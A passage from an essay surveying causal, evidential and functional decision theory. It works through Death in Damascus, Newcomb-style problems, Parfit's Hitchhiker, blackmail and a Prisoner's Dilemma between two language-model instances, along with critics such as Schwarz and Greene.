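His argument also suggests how a CDT agent might refuse Yudkowsky's ticket. If the man knows that Death has foreseen the random draw, he can treat its result as a fact about the world that matches Death's location. Following the draw then means certain death, so a ticket for that journey is worthless. But choosing a city outright seems to give him a 50% chance of surviving, so he no longer wants to follow the draw, which restarts the loop. The second repair can therefore prevent either the loop or the ticket purchase, but not both.

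In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow defends CDT by questioning the intuitions behind examples like these. In one of his cases, two boxes always have the same contents. Both hold $100 if a perfect predictor foresaw the agent taking the left box, and both hold $10 if it foresaw the right. An agent following EDT would pay up to $90 to take the left box. A friend who could see inside would think this a waste, because the right box contains the same amount. Gallow says the agent controls what it has reason to believe about the money, and mistakes this for control over the money itself. He recommends judging a choice as a better-informed onlooker would, like the well-wisher in Nozick's argument.

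This test supports CDT when applied to Ahmed's coin. A friend who had read Death's book would tell the man to go to the city not listed in it and save the fee. But the man hasn't read the book, and without the coin he will go to the city listed there. The test also gives CDT less support in the ticket case. If the friend knew that the man would follow the draw regardless, she would tell him to keep his dollar.

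### How Death decides whom to warn

An EDT agent avoids both the loop and the ticket. It expects to die wherever it goes, so it spends its last day wherever it would be more comfortable. An LDT agent also refuses the ticket, but first it asks how Death decides whom to warn.

Yudkowsky points out that Death cannot warn everyone who is about to die. Suppose a man will die in an accident if he stays in Damascus but not if he goes to Aleppo, and he would flee there if warned. The warning would save him and so be false. Death needs some other rule for such people, and Yudkowsky considers two. Under both, Death warns a person who will die after hearing the warning. Otherwise he stays silent and either lets any accident happen (Rule K) or spares the person (Rule L).

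Let d be the chance of a fatal event in Damascus on a given day and a the chance of one in Aleppo, and suppose the two are independent. The man lives in Damascus and leaves only if warned. His policy then leads to these results:

| Fatal event | Stays if warned (K or L) | Flees if warned (K) | Flees if warned (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither city | lives | lives | lives |
| Damascus only | warned, dies | not warned, dies | lives |
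| Aleppo only | lives | warned, dies | warned, dies |
| Both cities | warned, dies | warned, dies | warned, dies |
| Total risk | d | a + d − ad | a |

Under Rule K, a policy of fleeing exposes him to the accidents in both cities, so he should stay. Under Rule L, the policy replaces the risks of Damascus with those of Aleppo, so he should flee if Aleppo is safer. Yudkowsky suggests it would be even better to go somewhere especially safe, such as near the emergency room of a good hospital.

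For example, suppose the daily risk is 2 in 10,000 in Damascus (d) and 1 in 10,000 in Aleppo (a). Fleeing raises his risk to almost 3 in 10,000 under Rule K but lowers it to 1 in 10,000 under Rule L. If he doesn't know which rule Death follows, he needs to estimate the probability k that it is Rule K. His total risk if he flees is then a + k × d × (1 − a). With these figures, he should flee if k is below a threshold very close to 50% and stay if it is above.

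The agent works this out once, as a policy, so it has no reason to turn back on the road. It also knows that everyone who gets a warning dies under either rule, so a ticket that pays only if the holder survives is worthless.

Gibbard and Harper's original problem lacks these rules, and its book only records the city where Death expects to find the man. In that version, his policy cannot save him, and only smaller costs matter. Soares and Levinstein's functional decision theory (FDT), a version of LDT, therefore tells him to stay in Damascus and save the $1 it costs to flee. It also tells him to buy Ahmed's coin, because Death cannot foresee how it will land.

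The LDT answer is hardest to accept under Rule K, once the warning has come. A man whose policy is to stay now knows that he will die in an accident if he stays in Damascus, and that he would probably be safe in Aleppo. A CDT agent in his position would leave at once. Yudkowsky answers that if the man were the sort of person who fled, he would not have received this warning and might already have died in Aleppo. The policy of staying gives him the lowest risk on any ordinary day, even though following it today means he will die.

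## From these failures to logical and functional decision theory

Yudkowsky's objections to CDT go beyond wasted fees and bad tickets, but his page only names the others in its summary. He says that people who follow CDT would decide not to vote, would defect against their own clones, and would end up poorer in Newcomblike problems. He also calls CDT reflectively inconsistent, meaning that a CDT agent able to rewrite itself would stop using CDT. He argues for these claims in the guide's introduction for computer scientists and in Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*.

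In the voting example, Kodos beats Kang by 50,833 votes to 50,220. One more vote would not have helped Kang, but if 614 Kang supporters who reason alike stayed home, Kang lost because of their shared reasoning. An LDT agent therefore compares the likely benefit of the whole group voting with the total burden on the group.

The size of that group is hard to estimate because no two voters reason in exactly the same way. *When to take one box, when to take two* defends the causal answer, concluding that staying at home is rational on the usual assumptions, which leave out most people's actual motives for voting.

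The clone case avoids this difficulty. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a version in which an agent and her psychological twin choose in separate rooms. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent defects because this earns her $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so both leave with $1,000.

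### Surgery on the algorithm's output

CDT performs surgery on the physical act. LDT performs it further upstream, on the output of the agent's decision algorithm, which determines both the act and an accurate prediction of it. In Newcomb's Problem the graph is:

algorithm's output → {act, prediction}

prediction → contents of closed box

{act, contents of closed box} → payoff

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly and one gives 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, the other will too, although neither affects the other. Someone imagining a different answer should imagine it on both screens. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. Not every correlation is of this kind. If both calculators happen to be pink, replacing one with a green one would not change the colour of the other.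 An FDT agent treats the kitten's parasite like the colour, so it pets the kitten, and it treats Omega's prediction like the sum, so it takes one box.

The guide gives FDT this formula:

Q(s) = [argmax over π in Π of Σ U(o) · P(⌜Q = π⌝ ▷ o)](s)

Q is the algorithm the agent is running, and s is what the agent observes. Π is the set of available policies, and π is one of them. As before, U(o) is the value of outcome o, and the sum runs over all outcomes. ⌜Q = π⌝ is the statement that the algorithm outputs policy π, and P(⌜Q = π⌝ ▷ o) is the probability of o on the supposition that this is true. "Argmax" selects the policy with the highest sum, and the final (s) applies that policy to the agent's observation. The agent therefore picks its policy before taking the observation into account, which is why the man in Damascus stays there under Rule K even after Death has warned him.

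In Newcomb's Problem, FDT assigns the two options the same values as EDT, so an FDT agent also takes one box if Omega is right more than 50.05% of the time. In the tax version with a perfect Omega, the agent presses button Z and gets $999,100.

FDT gives these results only if the prediction depends on the agent's algorithm, so the predictor's accuracy alone doesn't determine what FDT recommends. A predictor might do better than 50.05% by looking at people's ages and school grades. Such evidence seems more like the parasite than the second calculator, so an FDT agent might take both boxes.

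EDT and FDT also disagree about the Termites Dilemma. An honest and very accurate predictor sends a landlord a letter asking for $1,000. The letter states that either the building has termites, which would cost $1,000,000, or the predictor foresaw that the landlord would pay, but not both. An EDT landlord pays because paying would be evidence that the building has no termites, even though the payment doesn't remove any. An FDT landlord refuses because a landlord with a policy of paying gets the letter whenever the building is sound. If the chance of termites is t, that policy costs an extra $1,000 × (1 − t) on average.

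### Paying to be bound, then paying to be released

In Yudkowsky's argument from coherence, a CDT agent knows at 7am that Omega will examine it at 7:30 and offer it the boxes at 8am. Committing at 7am to one-boxing would cause Omega to put the million in the closed box, so the agent pays an assistant $100 to threaten to shoot it if it takes the open box. Once Omega has gone, someone unexpectedly offers to send the assistant away for another $100. The agent accepts so that it can take the extra $1,000. If Omega foresaw all this, the closed box is empty and the agent ends up with $800. An LDT agent pays neither fee and gets the million.

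A CDT agent that could rewrite its own code at 7am would want its future self to one-box if Omega's information about it came from after 7am, and to two-box if the information was older. It would also want to cooperate with a clone made after 7am but defect against one made earlier, even if both clones were going to rewrite themselves in the same way. Yudkowsky calls the resulting algorithm, which differs from LDT, "Son-of-CDT".

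Arbital also has an example in which a CDT agent pays to remain ignorant. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Omega will fill the box after seeing the agent's choice, and a 90% chance that it will rely on a prediction. An agent that doesn't know which will happen takes one box, because a 10% chance of causing a $1,000,000 gain is worth more than $1,000. If it learns that Omega is relying on a prediction, it takes both. With a perfect Omega, being told reduces its average winnings from $1,000,000 to:

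0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,900

Before Omega acts, the agent would therefore pay up to $899,100 not to be told.

Yudkowsky and Soares report that the causal theorists Joyce and Simon Burgess regard this kind of inconsistency over time as rational. The agent's commitment can affect the box at 7am but not at 8am, so the agent has a reason to act differently at the two times. Yudkowsky concedes that coherence isn't enough to make a theory good. An agent using "Alphabetical Decision Theory", which always picks the first option in alphabetical order, would choose that theory over both CDT and LDT. Coherence can help to decide between theories only if they already give sensible advice.

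### Rachel, Irene and the hitchhiker

The argument about fairness begins with an old taunt to two-boxers: "If you're so rational, why aren't you rich?" Joyce answers it with a version of Newcomb's Problem in which a psychologist offers people $1,000, having already put $1,000,000 in the bank accounts of those he expected to refuse. Irene refuses and has the million, while Rachel accepts and has only the $1,000. Rachel says she was never going to have the million, so she was right to take the only money available. She admits she would like to be the refusing type, but this means "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice."

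Yudkowsky replies that the psychologist cares only about what people choose, not how they reach the choice. Rachel could have been rich by predictably refusing, whatever theory led her to refuse. By contrast, a predictor who hit CDT agents with a sledgehammer regardless of what they did would be unfair. Rachel says she cannot change her type, but her algorithm is determining that type as she decides.

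His other example is Parfit's Hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a selfish driver who is good at detecting lies offers a lift to town in return for $1,000 on arrival. Nobody can enforce the promise. Once in town, a CDT agent has no reason to pay, because it has already been rescued. An EDT agent wouldn't pay either, because paying would no longer be evidence of anything good. Both know this in advance, so neither can promise sincerely, and the driver leaves them behind. An FDT agent would pay once in town, so it can promise sincerely and gets the lift.

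Suppose the traveller's life is worth $1,000,000 to it and the driver judges promises correctly 99% of the time. The two policies are then worth:

pay in town: 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $989,010

refuse in town: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

A selfish driver has no reason to rescue someone who won't pay, so this example is much harder to dismiss as rigged to reward an arbitrary quirk. A causal theorist can reply that an ideal agent would control its face or find a way to bind itself. Yudkowsky answers that real people cannot control their faces that well. But Rachel's distinction still applies. She can agree that people benefit from being the kind who keep such promises and still deny that there is any reason to hand over the money in town.

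### Which alternatives to imagine

An FDT agent in town reasons that if it refused to pay, it would have died in the desert. Yudkowsky defends this reasoning against the objection that the agent is already in town and refusing would not send it back. He replies that the agent does not actually refuse, so there are no facts against which to check a description of a world where it does. Pearl's do() is one rule for imagining such a world and LDT uses another, and no fact requires an agent to decide by the causal rule.

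He adds that an algorithm can have only one output, so all but one of the alternatives are logically impossible anyway. Anyone who supposes that 91 is prime should suppose it is prime everywhere, and an agent who supposes that its algorithm has a different output should suppose it has that output everywhere it runs. An agent can check its predictions against reality only for the option it takes, and first-pass CDT's prediction for that option can be badly wrong, as it was in the tax problem.

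Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, denies that CDT asks anyone to imagine an impossible split between algorithm and act. When a two-boxer imagines taking one box, he says, she also imagines deciding to take one box, and the prediction is then wrong, which can happen with a fallible predictor. He also thinks the ordinary meaning of "if" favours CDT, because when the closed box is empty, someone would get nothing if they took only that box.

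Yudkowsky's argument removes one objection to LDT but gives no positive reason to prefer it. If no fact requires agents to use do(), none requires them to use LDT's rule either. He recommends that rule because it leads to coherent choices and higher payoffs, so this argument depends on the other two arguments.

### Supposing something impossible

FDT's formula does not yet determine what an agent should do in every case, because nobody has a general definition of the ▷ operator. Yudkowsky admits this and offers two partial methods. Timeless decision theory adds logical facts to a causal graph and applies do() to them, but someone has to supply the graph, and the theory may be unable to represent anything more complicated than the same algorithm running in two places. Proof-based decision theory assumes that the algorithm has a certain output and derives what follows, but it gives strange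 results in some cases.

He argues that CDT was no better off when philosophers treated its counterfactuals as given. That comparison is now less favourable to FDT, because Pearl has explained how to learn causal structure from observation and experiment, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that FDT has no such account of logical dependence. They point out that mathematicians can reason sensibly about unproved statements that may turn out to be impossible, and they regard the remaining difficulty as technical.

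Schwarz thinks it is more serious. In ordinary mathematics, everything follows from a contradiction. If FDT one-boxes, then supposing that it two-boxes would imply that the closed box is empty, that the box contains a million, and that it contains a round square. He also asks whether supposing a different answer to this problem would change FDT's answers to other problems. If so, FDT may recommend an act because of the benefits of some other act in an unrelated problem.

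Some later work tries to fill this gap. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, addresses FDT's need for a theory of impossible suppositions. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* avoids such suppositions altogether. It also deliberately gives no general definition of when two algorithms are the same. The difficulty of defining this is one of the philosopher Will MacAskill's objections to FDT.

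### One CDT agent among ninety-nine LDT agents

Yudkowsky had hoped to show that LDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in every fair problem, and better in some. Wei Dai, who helped develop LDT, suggested a counterexample. In a tournament of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, 99 LDT agents and one CDT agent each play everyone else once. Under the guide's payoffs, two cooperators get $2 each and two defectors get $1 each, while a lone defector gets $3 and the other player gets nothing.

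The LDT agents cooperate, because if one of them defected, they all would. Each earns $2 in each of its 98 games against other LDT agents and nothing against the CDT agent, for a total of $196. The CDT agent defects and earns $3 in each of its 99 games, for a total of $297.

In Arbital's *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, Yudkowsky replies that a slightly different LDT agent whose choices were independent of the others' would also defect and do just as well, so the advantage doesn't come from CDT itself. He also argues that the contest is unfair because the LDT agents face opponents who copy their choices, while the CDT agent doesn't.

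To show how far CDT and LDT differ about fairness, Yudkowsky imagines a $20 bill in the street. Omega has already bombed an orphanage if the LDT algorithm's output is to pick up the bill. The CDT agent takes the money and thinks the LDT agent could have done so without making anything worse. Yudkowsky concedes that this example is enough to refute the claim that LDT does well on a strictly larger class of fair problems. He also accepts that the tournament seems fairly natural.

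The result depends on who else is playing. Each of the 100 players would earn $198 if all followed LDT and $99 if all followed CDT. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes judging theories in roughly this way, by how well a population would do if something such as education or policy made everyone follow the same one. Sjölander also complains that writers on both sides say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. The definition matters in this tournament because LDT wins when each theory has a population to itself, but CDT wins when one CDT agent joins a population of LDT agents.

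### Blackmail and the measure of success

Schwarz's best-known objection to FDT concerns blackmail. In his example, a man can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never be in a similar situation again. Under FDT, he should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since the man is already being blackmailed and it is too late to prevent that.

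FDT's advice depends on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, exposure costs $1,000,000 and the blackmailer wants $1,000. If she wrongly targets a refuser with probability e, refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000. FDT therefore recommends refusing only when e is below 0.1%. With Schwarz's $1 demand and the same cost of exposure, e would have to be below one in a million. His example needs an extraordinarily reliable blackmailer, but given one, FDT does recommend that the unlucky victim accept ruin rather than pay $1.

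Schwarz also questions whether FDT agents do better. Among people who have already received a blackmail demand, those who pay do better than those who refuse. FDT agents do better on average only if one also counts the people who never received a demand because they would have refused. He accepts that an engineer might care about this wider average when designing a selfish agent, but he prefers to compare theories within each decision problem, however it arose.

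In another of his cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he values being alive. His father probably faced the same choice and used FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might never have existed, so FDT recommends having them. A CDT agent in his position remains childless and has a better life. Unlike in the hitchhiker's case, the man's own willingness to have children did not help cause his birth. It still matters under FDT because he and his father used the same theory.

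Schwarz would rather change agents' desires than their decision theory. If a prisoner cares as much about her twin's sentence as her own, she can stay silent under CDT. A proud blackmail victim may prefer exposure to paying. This plausibly explains why people often cooperate, but it doesn't help a selfish agent facing its twin, and agents with the altered desires still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

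In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) treats the disagreement as one about experimental design. If a researcher varies the act while holding the prediction fixed, two-boxing earns $1,000 more. If the researcher instead varies the agent's decision theory before the prediction, theories that recommend one-boxing earn far more. Greene argues that the second experiment is a better test of rational decision-making, and that Omega rewards agents for being predicted to one-box, not for being irrational.

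This supports one-boxing in the usual story but doesn't fully support FDT. Greene starts the experiment when the agent can first adopt a theory. If Omega made its prediction before the agent was born, the results would measure the process that created the agent rather than the quality of its decisions. FDT would still recommend one-boxing if that prediction depended on the agent's algorithm. Greene also suspects that no theory does best in every fair test.

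### LessWrong's 2026 entry

LessWrong's separate entry "Causal Decision Theory", revised in 2026, applies the clone dilemma to Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic. Two instances of the model play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each knows that most instances make the same choice, for similar reasons. CDT still seems to recommend defecting, because neither instance's output can physically affect the other's.

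"Most" may not be enough to justify cooperation. If the instances match with probability q whichever option one chooses, the expected tournament payoff is $2 × q for cooperating and $3 − $2 × q for defecting. Even if all of that matching reflects subjunctive dependence, cooperation is better only when q is above 75%.

Yudkowsky describes FDT as a causal theory that intervenes at a different point, but warns that calling it a version of CDT would confuse people. He adds that Wei Dai suspects a finished LDT might instead develop from an improved EDT.

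The entry is less reliable about the academic response. Yudkowsky claims that academic supporters of CDT refused to hear the modern critique and still recognise only EDT as a rival. But Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions before the editors rejected it. *The Journal of Philosophy* published Soares and Levinstein's defence of FDT in 2020.
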